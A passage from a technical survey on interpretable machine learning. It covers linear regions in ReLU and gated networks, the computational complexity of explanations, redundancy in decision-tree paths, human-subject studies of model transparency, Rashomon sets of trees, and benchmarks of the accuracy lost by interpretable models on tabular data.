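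OpenBox collects the regions that contain training examples and adds new ones as new inputs arrive, instead of computing that complete list. The table shows the number of regions it found and the number of conceivable patterns of active units. A training rule kept the constrained networks' weights nonnegative and pushed many of them to zero.

| Task | Conceivable patterns | Regions, ordinary network | Regions, constrained network |
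|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with two features | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The constraint lowered accuracy on coats and pullovers only from 86.8% to 86.7%. A network with three occupied regions is about as simple as the loan example in this respect, but boots and bags are easy to tell apart, and even logistic regression was right 99.7% of the time. The clothing networks had only ten hidden units before the output layer, and larger networks have many more regions.

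### Why the regions of a larger network defeat a reader

*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates a 2014 result by Montúfar and colleagues, who constructed networks whose number of regions grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth. Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than these constructions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that at the start of training the average number of activation patterns is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this bound during training, even when they had the network memorise its data.

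Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every region of some small trained networks. Their algorithm starts in one region and uses a linear program for each hidden unit to check whether that unit's inequality forms one of the region's sides. It then crosses each side into the next region and repeats. The table gives average counts for networks with 16 units in each hidden layer.

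| Hidden layers | Regions with four inputs | Regions with five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

With one hidden layer, the boundaries are hyperplanes, and the counts match the earlier formula R(m, d). In deeper layers the boundaries bend, because a unit's input changes wherever an earlier unit switches on or off. The largest network in the table has 64 hidden units and fewer than 1,000 weights and constants, but it divides the input space into 5 million regions. That is far below Hanin and Rolnick's bound of about a billion, but still far too many for a person to read.

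These tests only required separating three round clusters of points with the same spread. If the clusters are equally common, the best possible classifier picks the nearest cluster centre and needs three regions. The number of regions in a network can therefore be a poor measure of how complicated its task is. Many neighbouring regions may have nearly the same formula, in which case a short description could summarise them well, but someone would have to find it and prove that it holds.

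Individual regions are fairly simple. Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of sides is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the size of the network. With five inputs and four hidden layers, the average was 9.8. But counting every region soon became impractical. They stopped after 8 million for a network with 128 hidden units on an eight-feature dataset of California house prices.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that merely counting the regions is intractable in the worst case, even with one hidden layer. The formula R(m, d) avoids this difficulty only when the hyperplanes are in general position. The paper also notes that researchers define regions in several ways, which can give different counts. For example, two neighbouring patterns of active units may have the same formula,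 and some definitions count them as one region.

The total number of regions doesn't matter much for explaining past decisions, because OpenBox only needs the regions that applicants fall in. It matters more for counterfactuals and proofs, because a counterfactual may lie in a region that no applicant has fallen in, and a proof has to cover every region. Verification programs usually avoid listing the regions by representing each unit's state as a 0 or 1 in a mixed-integer program, where the solver tries to exclude many combinations of states at once. This can work well for small networks, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

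A ReLU network has one advantage over the classifier in the loan example. Its output never jumps, because the formulas of neighbouring regions agree along their shared boundary. An applicant's probability would not jump from 0.27 to 0.48 on the third anniversary of their first credit account. Because the output is continuous, proving that more debt never helps an applicant requires checking only the sign of debt's weight, but in every region.

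### Networks whose gates are flat

Some researchers have redesigned networks so that every gate is a half-space of the input space. In *Gated Linear Networks*, Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019) give each unit a few fixed hyperplanes, chosen at random before training. Which of the unit's weight vectors applies depends on which side of each hyperplane the input lies, so a unit with four hyperplanes has 16 weight vectors.

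Every unit in a Gated Linear Network (GLN) makes its own prediction of the class probability. It converts the probabilities from the previous layer into logits, takes their weighted sum and converts the result back into a probability. If two earlier units give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, their logits are 0.41 and 1.39. With weights of one half each, the weighted sum is 0.90 and the unit's probability is 0.71. If the input were on the other side of a hyperplane, the weights might be 1 and 0, and the unit would output 0.6.

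The next layer immediately turns the probability back into a logit, so the two conversions cancel. Apart from limits that keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1, the whole network therefore computes

p = σ(W_L(x) … W₂(x)W₁(x)z₀)

where z₀ contains the logits of the initial predictions, usually rescaled features, and each matrix Wᵢ(x) depends on x only through the hyperplanes. As with OpenBox, multiplying the matrices gives the exact linear formula behind a prediction. In a GLN, however, the boundaries are known before training and never bend. Each unit's training problem is also convex, so it has no poor local optima to get stuck in.

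A short list of hyperplanes can define many regions. Ten units with four hyperplanes each have 40 hyperplanes, which fit on a page if there are only five features. But by the formula R(m, d), they can divide the space into as many as 760,099 regions. The random directions also mean nothing to a reader, and they may miss the boundaries that matter.

The Deep Linearly Gated Network (DLGN) learns its hyperplanes. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduces it and treats a network as a mixture of very simple local models, one for each path through the hidden units. A path includes one unit from each layer and contributes to the output only if all its units are active. In a ReLU network, the inputs that activate a path can form a complicated shape. In one of the paper's single-input examples, the path is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and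 again between 2.5 and 3.5.

A DLGN avoids such shapes by splitting the work between two networks. The first computes the gates and has no ReLUs, so each unit's score is a linear function of the input, however deep the unit is. The second supplies the values. In the simplest version, the output is

ŷ(x) = Σ_π g_π f_π(x)

where π runs over the paths, g_π is the path's value, and f_π(x) is 1 if all the gates on the path are open and 0 otherwise. With L layers, each path is active in an intersection of L half-spaces, which is a convex region. A computer can add up all the paths for less than twice the cost of running a ReLU network of the same size.

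Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* to see how training changes the gates. They labelled artificial data with 100 features using an oblique tree with 15 splits, then trained a DLGN with four layers of 20 units. Before training, none of the network's 80 hyperplanes was close to any of the tree's splits. After training, every split had at least one hyperplane close to it, and 13 of the 80 were close to the tree's first split.

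They then used these clusters to build a tree. The procedure takes the centre of the largest cluster as the first split, divides the data, trains a new DLGN on each part and repeats. The table shows test accuracy on three artificial datasets of this kind.

| Features | GLN | DLGN | Tree from DLGNs | ReLU network | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.8% | 96.1% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 57.3% |
| 100 | 61.3% | 94.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 54.5% |
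| 500 | 59.6% | 65.1% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 51.5% |

The GLN results suggest that flat gates help little on these datasets unless training can move them. CART fails because the labels are balanced on both sides of each true split, as in the exclusive-or pattern. The datasets suit the DLGN unusually well because their true boundaries are hyperplanes. On 20 real tabular datasets, the DLGN's accuracy averaged 86.0%, compared with 84.5% for the ReLU network and 86.3% for a random forest. But the ReLU network was probably poorly tuned, since it reached only 66.2% on one credit dataset where a linear classifier reached 70.7%.

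A DLGN thus provides a complete list of the places where its prediction can change, which an ordinary ReLU network doesn't. In the version whose path values are constants, a feature with zero weight in every gate cannot affect any decision. But the model is too large to simulate by hand. The one with 80 hyperplanes has 8,000 gate weights and 160,000 paths, and if half the gates in each layer are open, each prediction sums 10,000 path values. The tree is easier to follow, but it is a different, less accurate model, so it can't exactly explain the DLGN's decisions.

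### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Complexity theory offers a way to compare models without counting regions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose that one kind of model is more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions more easily. They study classifiers with yes-or-no features and consider four questions:

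- What is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reverse the decision?
- Is a given set of answers a sufficient reason, meaning that it fixes the decision whatever the other answers are?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason?
- If only some of the answers are known, how many ways of completing the form lead to approval?

The loan example shows what a sufficient reason is, although its features are numbers. For an applicant with r = 8, debt alone is a sufficient reason for refusal, because even 40 years of history gives a logit of only −0.4. For the applicant with r = 3 and h = 2, neither feature alone is a sufficient reason, because the applicant would be approved with the same debt and four years of history, or with the same history and no debt.

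*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to ensembles, which combine several models by voting. In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can always answer in time that grows polynomially with the model's size. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, and "harder" means that the problem belongs to a class that most theorists believe lies above NP.

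| Question | Tree | Linear model | ReLU network | Ensemble of trees or linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Check a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Harder | Harder |
| Count completions | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

As most people would expect, trees and linear models are easier to check than ReLU networks, but neither trees nor linear models are better on every question. The fewest changes needed to alter a linear model's decision are easy to find because each answer adds a fixed amount to the score. An algorithm can sort the possible changes by how far they move the score in the needed direction and make the largest ones first. Counting completions is hard because many different combinations of weights may add up to nearly the same total. It becomes manageable if the weights are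 small whole numbers, as in a points-based scorecard.

Ensembles quickly lose the advantages of the models they combine. Combining just two linear models makes most of these questions hard to answer. Ensembles of trees are easier to analyze if they contain few trees, because a computer can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees of 16 leaves have at most 4,096 combinations, while 100 such trees could have about 10¹²⁰. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier for a computer to explain than many shallow ones.

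These results also limit what explicit regions can guarantee, because a classifier with two regions and a linear model in each can be hard to check when its features are yes-or-no answers. Suppose a gate with one hyperplane sends an application to the second region if a weighted sum of its answers is at least T, and to the first region otherwise. The first region always refuses, and the second approves if the same sum is at most T. The lender then approves only applications whose weighted sum is exactly T. Deciding whether any such application exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The programs in the loan example are easy to solve because debt and credit history can take any value in a range.

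Worst-case hardness may not matter much in practice. Twenty yes-or-no features give only about a million possible applications, so a computer can try them all. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) used mixed-integer programming to find provably nearest counterfactuals for large ensembles within seconds, although the problem is hard in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. No person could read a tree with a million leaves, but it counts as easy in the table because the time allowed grows with the size of the model.

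### Conditions that a tree path does not need

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that the path to a leaf, which people often treat as the explanation of a tree's decision, can contain conditions that make no difference. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt, in arrears or unemployed, and a tree tests these in that order. An applicant who is only unemployed follows the path "not bankrupt, not in arrears, unemployed". Unemployment alone is enough for refusal, so the first two conditions are irrelevant.

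Reordering the tests doesn't solve this problem. Whichever ground for refusal is tested last, an applicant to whom only that ground applies has to go through all the other tests first. With 20 grounds instead of three, some path would have 20 conditions when one is enough for refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that this holds for every tree that represents such a rule correctly, including the smallest one.

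Redundant conditions are also common in trees fitted to real data. Izza and colleagues examined trees of depth six or less from a commercial program for optimal classification trees. On a lending dataset, 73% of the paths contained at least one redundant feature, and on average a quarter of the features on those paths were redundant. The share of paths with a redundant feature was 38% on German credit records and 28% on recidivism data. In published examples of optimal sparse trees, the share ranged from 55% to 75%. One path in a tree from GOSDT or its predecessor tested five features when two were enough.

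The full path is still a correct record of what the tree computed. It misleads only if a reader takes every condition on it as a reason for the outcome. A doctor who reads it that way might pay attention to symptoms that didn't affect the diagnosis. The reader can't tell from the path alone which conditions are redundant, because whether a condition matters depends on the classes of the other leaves.

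Removing the unnecessary conditions takes very little computing time. An algorithm drops one feature's conditions from the path and checks whether the remaining conditions allow an input to reach a leaf with a different class. If they do, it restores the dropped conditions; otherwise it leaves them out. After trying every feature on the path, it has an explanation from which no other feature can be removed. Trying the features in a different order can produce a different explanation, and neither is necessarily the shortest, since finding the shortest is hard even for a single tree.

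## Whether people understand the regions and whether the regions are stable

Counting thresholds and weights is an easy way to compare how readable two models are. Billa and colleagues use tree size and sparsity for this in a benchmark of 216 datasets, because many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgement, which is hard to measure consistently at that scale. But a short formula is only useful if people can work with it. Experiments can test whether people predict the model's output correctly, notice its mistakes and make better decisions with its help.

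### Clear and opaque versions of the same model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

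The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights.

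Seeing the model's weights did not help participants estimate the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately. Their estimates were much better with any version of the model than with none, but would have been better still if they had copied its predictions. Their estimates differed from the predictions of the clear two-feature model about as much as from those of the opaque eight-feature one.

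Transparency made people worse at correcting a serious mistake by the model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added the same amount for every bathroom. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth.

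In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In a fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, but warning people that the apartment was unusual removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

A classifier with explicit regions could give this kind of warning whenever an input falls in a region with few training examples, but it would not flag an unusual apartment in a region with many. The experiments used a single linear formula without regions, and the participants were laypeople, so experts using a gated model might behave differently.

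### Trees compared with linear formulas

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether people understand rules or weights better. It also describes a new experiment with 340 people, in which a neural network used six features to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. One group saw a decision tree of depth two or three that imitated the network, another saw a linear formula with three or six terms, and a third saw a mixture of the two. The trees and formulas agreed with the network on 90% of the cases.

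Participants first guessed the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and following the explanation perfectly 90%. With the tree in view, participants were right on 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines, which is 11 to 15 points below the 90% they could have reached, on trees with at most three tests per path. About 300 other people failed a simple comprehension check beforehand and did not take part, so the general public would probably do worse.

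The better format depended on the data and on whether people had to remember it. For mushrooms, with the explanation in view, accuracy was 78.7% with the tree and 65.6% with the linear formula. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better there because the mushroom data were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller than the one for wine. When people worked from memory, accuracy with the tree fell to 63.9% on both datasets, while accuracy with the formula did not fall significantly and was 72.3% on wine. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a pilot, where people who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates close to the model's prediction before seeing that prediction.

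Participants then tried to reverse the network's answer in 40 more cases by changing one feature. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with the formula and 26.8% with the tree. Some attempts failed because a change that crossed the explanation's boundary did not always cross the network's, which would not happen if the model were its own explanation.

In interviews with 24 students, some did only rough sums with the largest terms, and others ignored the numbers and went by whether each feature was high or low. Some reversed a decision by repeating a change they had made in an earlier case. That shortcut would be riskier with several regions, because the same change can have the opposite effect in a region with a different local model.

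### Tests of models with regions

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* includes a user study of CALMs, models that use one of several curves for each feature. Twenty-five people answered questions about how the hour affects bicycle rentals, first using a CALM's curves and then a pairwise model's heatmaps. They were right 54% of the time with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert, the figures were 65.4% and 30.8%.

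Those percentages come from only two questions. On the one about how long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, 40% of people answered correctly with the curves and 12% with the heatmaps. On the other, 68% answered correctly with the curves and 56% with the heatmaps. Everyone used the curves first, after a practice round on a simpler model, and had no such practice for the heatmaps, so the order and the practice may account for part of the gap. Even with the curves, people got nearly half of the answers wrong.

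The small study by Ismail and colleagues of a gated mixture of linear models is the only other direct test described here. Neither study tested whether people notice a gated model's mistakes or make better decisions with it. The surveys about InterpretCC and the linear competitors measured people's preferences.

The clearest result for design is that local models should have few terms, since people found two much easier to work with than eight. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between three and six terms, or between trees of depth two and three, but with about 28 people per combination of conditions they could have missed a moderate difference. None of these experiments varied the number of regions. The CALM paper suggests that people can read two curves for a feature at a glance but not eight, a judgement based on looking at the plots. Reading a gated linear model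 also requires following a path and then adding up a formula, and the experiments mostly tested these skills separately.

### How a small change in the data moves a boundary

Even if people can understand the regions, the regions may depend on which examples happened to be in the training data. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers and uses two local rules. People with a short credit history get a loan if their debts are below 20% of their income, and people with a long history get one if their debts are below 50%. The threshold that the gate uses to separate short histories from long ones can be either three years or five.

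The choice of threshold matters only for people with three to five years of history and debts of 20% to 50% of income. Suppose the records include 40 such people, of whom 21 repaid and 19 defaulted, and the classifier makes 100 errors on everyone else.

| Sample | Errors with a three-year threshold | Errors with a five-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 21 repaid, 19 defaulted | 119 | 121 |
| 19 repaid, 21 defaulted | 121 | 119 |

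With the first sample, the lender chooses a cutoff of three years of history. The second sample replaces two of the borrowers who repaid with two who defaulted, and the lender chooses five years. Accuracy is 88.1% both times. But the first classifier approves an applicant with four years of history and debts of 30%, while the second refuses the same applicant, and each decision has a clear and correct explanation.

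In a deeper tree, a different first split can change every region below it. A soft gate makes the change in probability more gradual, but the decision can still flip. Gated mixtures fitted to the same data can also differ if fitting starts from a different point.

### How many trees are almost equally good

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that are almost as good as the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it for trees using the same score as GOSDT, the share of training errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf. A tree belongs to the set if

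score ≤ (1 + ε) × best score

The loan classifier is a tree with four leaves. With λ = 0.01, its two versions score 0.159 and 0.161 on the first sample. If 0.159 is the best possible score, both belong to the set at ε = 0.02.

Xin and colleagues were the first to list every such tree for real datasets, using an adapted version of GOSDT's search. The table gives approximate set sizes, calculated from their run times and the number of trees found per second. ε is 0.10 for every dataset except the voting records, where it is 0.15.

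| Data | Examples | Yes-or-no features | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting records | 435 | 32 | 1 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 15 | 21,000 |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,907 | 12 | 265,000 |
| Bar coupons | 1,913 | 15 | 5.1 million |
| Monk 2 | 169 | 11 | 106 million |
| Expensive-restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million |

The voting records show that one tree can stand out clearly. The number of trees also depends heavily on the settings. For COMPAS, halving the leaf penalty to 0.005 and raising ε to 0.15 gives about a trillion.

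These counts don't measure how often the trees disagree about a person. On the exclusive-or square, for example, a tree that tests x₁ first and one that tests x₂ first count as different trees but make identical predictions. The counts also leave out many possible thresholds, since the COMPAS data had only four cut-offs for age. *ArborEnum* (2026) presents an algorithm that works with numerical features directly, and its experiments show that coarse cut-offs can miss many good trees, important features and conflicting predictions.

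The trees in a set can have quite different structures. On Monk 2, the first splits of the good trees varied widely, although Xin and colleagues had expected most of them to start with the same split. The ten best trees were also diverse.

Refitting a model on resampled data reveals only a small part of this variety. The full search took 46 seconds on Monk 2. In the same time, fitting trees to resampled data produced about 20,000 distinct trees, most of which did not score well enough to belong to the set.

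### Living with several good partitions

One response is to look for regions that persist when the model is refitted. The CALM paper refitted its models on five overlapping parts of each of 24 datasets. For 71% of the 376 features, all five refits either split on the same other features or made no split. When a rule recurred in at least three refits, its threshold typically varied by 0.08 standard deviations of the feature.

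This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Any two refits shared three quarters of their training data, and around half of the features could not split in a given refit because their effects varied too little. The remaining 29% of features, four or five per dataset, had regions that changed at least once. Refits on bootstrap samples, which vary the data more, lowered agreement by one to three points.

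A developer can also use the Rashomon set to find which trees could become the best after a small change in the data. Removing 1% of the examples changes the score of any tree by at most 0.01, so the tree that is best afterwards was at most 0.02 behind the original best. If the original best score was 0.20, the new best tree must already be in the set at ε = 0.10. When Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the examples, good trees usually remained good, although the best one sometimes changed.

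Another response is to report what all good models have in common. Xin and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest importance of each feature across the set of good trees. In data on who accepts a coupon for a bar, two features recording how often a person goes to bars were the most important in every good tree, which is a stronger finding than their importance in one tree. In the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences were very important in some good trees, but this doesn't show that every good tree depends on them. When the set is too large to store, a random sample of its trees can give a good estimate of these ranges.

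Xin and colleagues also argue that users should choose among the good trees instead of accepting the one an algorithm returns. A doctor might ask for the smallest tree above a certain accuracy, or for one that avoids an unreliable measurement. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) makes such choices more practical by producing trees from best score to worst, so the search can stop after a chosen number.

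The choice among good trees is still arbitrary. A lender could pick the tree that earns it the most money, and a refused applicant could point to an equally accurate tree that would have approved the loan. In the loan example, the data give almost no reason to prefer three years to five, yet the decision for 40 people depends on which one the tree uses. The lender could at least check which applicants the good trees disagree about and have a person review those cases.

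Opaque networks vary too, but the variation is harder to see. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Two networks that each classify 97.5% of cases correctly could disagree on as many as 5% of them. Someone would have to compare the two networks' predictions to find those cases, because reading the weights would not reveal them. When a threshold in an explicit gate moves from three years to five, anyone can see the change and work out whom it affects.

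## How much accuracy is lost on benchmarks

Rudin's claim that simple classifiers lose almost no accuracy on tabular data with meaningful features can be tested. Published tests disagree, partly because they compare simple classifiers with different opaque models, including ordinary neural networks, tuned ensembles of trees and tabular foundation models. A simple classifier that matches an ordinary neural network may be less accurate than a tabular foundation model.

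### What each side predicts

Rudin's argument starts from the Rashomon set. If many different models fit a dataset about equally well, one of them may well be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) developed the idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, using the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a large class that do nearly as well as the best one. As a rough illustration, suppose that N simple models lie scattered through the large class like random draws, and that the ratio is r. The chance that none of them is nearly as good as the best is

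(1 − r)^N

With r = 0.001 and N = 10,000, the probability that no simple model is good is about 0.00005, so a good one almost certainly exists. With r at one in a million, that probability is 0.99. The weak point is the assumption that simple models are scattered at random among all models. Simple models share a form, so they can all fail on the same problem, as linear classifiers do on the exclusive-or square.

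Noisy data strengthen the case for simple models. If a share ρ of the labels is flipped at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a

With a fifth of the labels flipped, classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 77% and 74%, so a five-point gap shrinks to three. Noise also makes a flexible model's results vary more between samples. In a later paper, Semenova, Rudin and others argue that developers who choose settings on held-out data tend to choose simpler models when labels are noisy, and that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios.

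Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), however, argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features jointly, because the number of possible interaction terms grows too quickly to include them all. Trees can represent such interactions but become large and cumbersome. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it implies that the loss should be greatest where the features almost determine the outcome and there are enough examples to learn how they interact.

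The two sides therefore agree about small, noisy tables. They differ about how many real problems look like that.

### Transparent models against one another

Billa and colleagues ran a very large comparison of readable models. They count sixteen methods, although four of these appear twice because they can predict both numbers and classes. The classification half covers seven methods on 79 two-class datasets:

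- logistic regression
- greedy decision trees and the optimal trees of GOSDT
- the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature and a few surfaces for pairs of features
- a second additive model, IGANN, which fits its curves with neural networks
- naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class
- nearest neighbours, which copies the commonest class among similar training examples

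Each method had up to 50 trials to find good settings, and trees could be at most six levels deep. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags. The EBM scored slightly higher than the rest and naive Bayes scored clearly lowest, while the scores of the other five overlapped too much to rank them.

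Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would perform best from properties of the data, such as size, class balance and the overlap between classes. They succeeded only for regression, where the EBM and short fitted equations performed best and linear models performed worst. For classification, the only clear pattern was that logistic regression did relatively better, and greedy trees relatively worse, when a single feature separated the classes well.

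Although the methods' ranks overlapped across the 79 datasets, the gap between the best and worst method on a single dataset was often noticeable, so a developer should try several. Among the tree methods, GOSDT produced much smaller trees than greedy methods did, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to fit them.

The study has no opaque baseline, so it can't show what any of these models cost.

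### Additive models against three opponents

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models, including opaque ones, on twenty tabular datasets. They used 68,500 runs to search for good settings and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This means that more interpretable models don't always predict worse, but an additive model could still be less accurate on many of the datasets.

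*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a review of published applications by Doohan, Kook and Burke, likewise found that neither consistently performed better. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features, though their advantage narrowed over time. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, reports that the review covered 143 papers and 430 datasets, and treats the result as a reason to question the use of boosted trees. But the review compared additive models with neural networks, and boosted trees are often more accurate than neural networks on tabular data.

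TabArena, a continually updated public benchmark, allows a more direct comparison. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets, training about 25 million model instances. They ran most models with the default settings and 200 random ones, and could blend the predictions from several settings. The table shows results on nine two-class datasets. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The network is an ordinary neural network, LightGBM is a boosted-tree program, and TabICL is a 2025 foundation model run with default settings.

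| Data | Linear | EBM | Network | LightGBM | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Android malware | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| Bank marketing | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.764 |
| Blood donation | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.737 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Customer churn | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.924 |
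| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
| Insurance purchase | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.752 | 0.761 | 0.756 |
| Marketing campaign | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

The EBM never scores more than 0.009 below any of the three opaque models, and on average it scores 0.001 below the network and 0.003 below LightGBM. Linear models lose much more on churn and credit-card default, so allowing some curvature or interaction helps there. On these tables, Rudin's claim holds for additive models but not always for linear ones.

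The overall rankings are much less favourable to the EBM. TabArena rates models by how often they win, and a model rated 400 points above another should win ten times as often as it loses to it. In June 2025 the EBM had a rating of 1292, against 1334 for the ordinary network and 1532 for LightGBM. It would therefore beat the network in 44% of comparisons but LightGBM in only 20%. Neural networks vary widely in strength, and two designed for tables, RealMLP and TabM, had ratings of 1569 and 1552. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an undated copy of a later leaderboard, puts the gap between the EBM and LightGBM at about 160 points, which would give the EBM 28% of the wins.

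The table and the ratings are consistent because a narrow win affects a rating as much as a large one. A model that lost by 0.001 on every dataset would have a very low rating, though the difference would hardly matter in practice. Erickson and colleagues also report that, on average, the best method on each dataset had an error 14% lower than the EBM's, 8% lower than LightGBM's and 31% lower than the linear model's. For two-class tasks the error is one minus the AUC, so the airline data weigh heavily in these averages. The EBM's error there is nearly three times LightGBM's (0.014 against 0.005), even though both models rank almost every pair of passengers correctly.

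The ratings also include 13 regression tasks, and additive models did badly on some of them. The EBM's rating of 1292 is for a blend of several fitted EBMs, which is harder to read than a single one. With default settings, the EBM's rating was 1202, about level with LightGBM's default of 1206, so most of LightGBM's lead came from tuning and blending.

### Single trees lose more

An additive model has no gate, so the EBM's results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using explicit regions. None of TabArena's 16 models was a single decision tree. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) includes one in the comparison that tests its own method. The scores are F1, averaged with equal weight for each class.

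| Data | Examples | Logistic regression | Single tree | Network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.815 |
| Bank churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.942 |
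| Gesture phases | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.596 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.908 | 0.974 |

The single tree is less accurate than the network by 0.9 to 18.4 points (median 2.6) and than XGBoost by 1.5 to 19.0 points (median 4.2). It is more accurate than the random forest on forest cover and car ratings. Comparing the tree only with the random forest would therefore show no loss of accuracy on those two datasets, although XGBoost is more accurate than the tree by 9.8 and 4.2 points.

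A single tree can also be too large to read. One that scores 0.844 on half a million forest plots probably has far too many leaves for a person to take in. Billa and colleagues capped depth at six because deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. With such a cap, the gap on forest cover would probably be wider than the table shows.

On German credit, logistic regression beats both the tree and the network and is 1.5 points behind XGBoost. A developer who can choose between a tree and a logistic regression for each problem loses less accuracy than one who always uses a tree. Choosing the better of the two for each dataset in the table still leaves a median gap of 3.6 points to XGBoost, and this figure understates the gap because it depends on choosing the better model by its test score.

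An older result shows how a gap of this size can be made to look small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Suppose predictive power means the improvement over always guessing the most common class. If guessing is wrong 30% of the time and the complex model 10%, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is wrong 12% of the time, which is only two percentage points more but means a fifth more errors.

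### The opponent has become stronger

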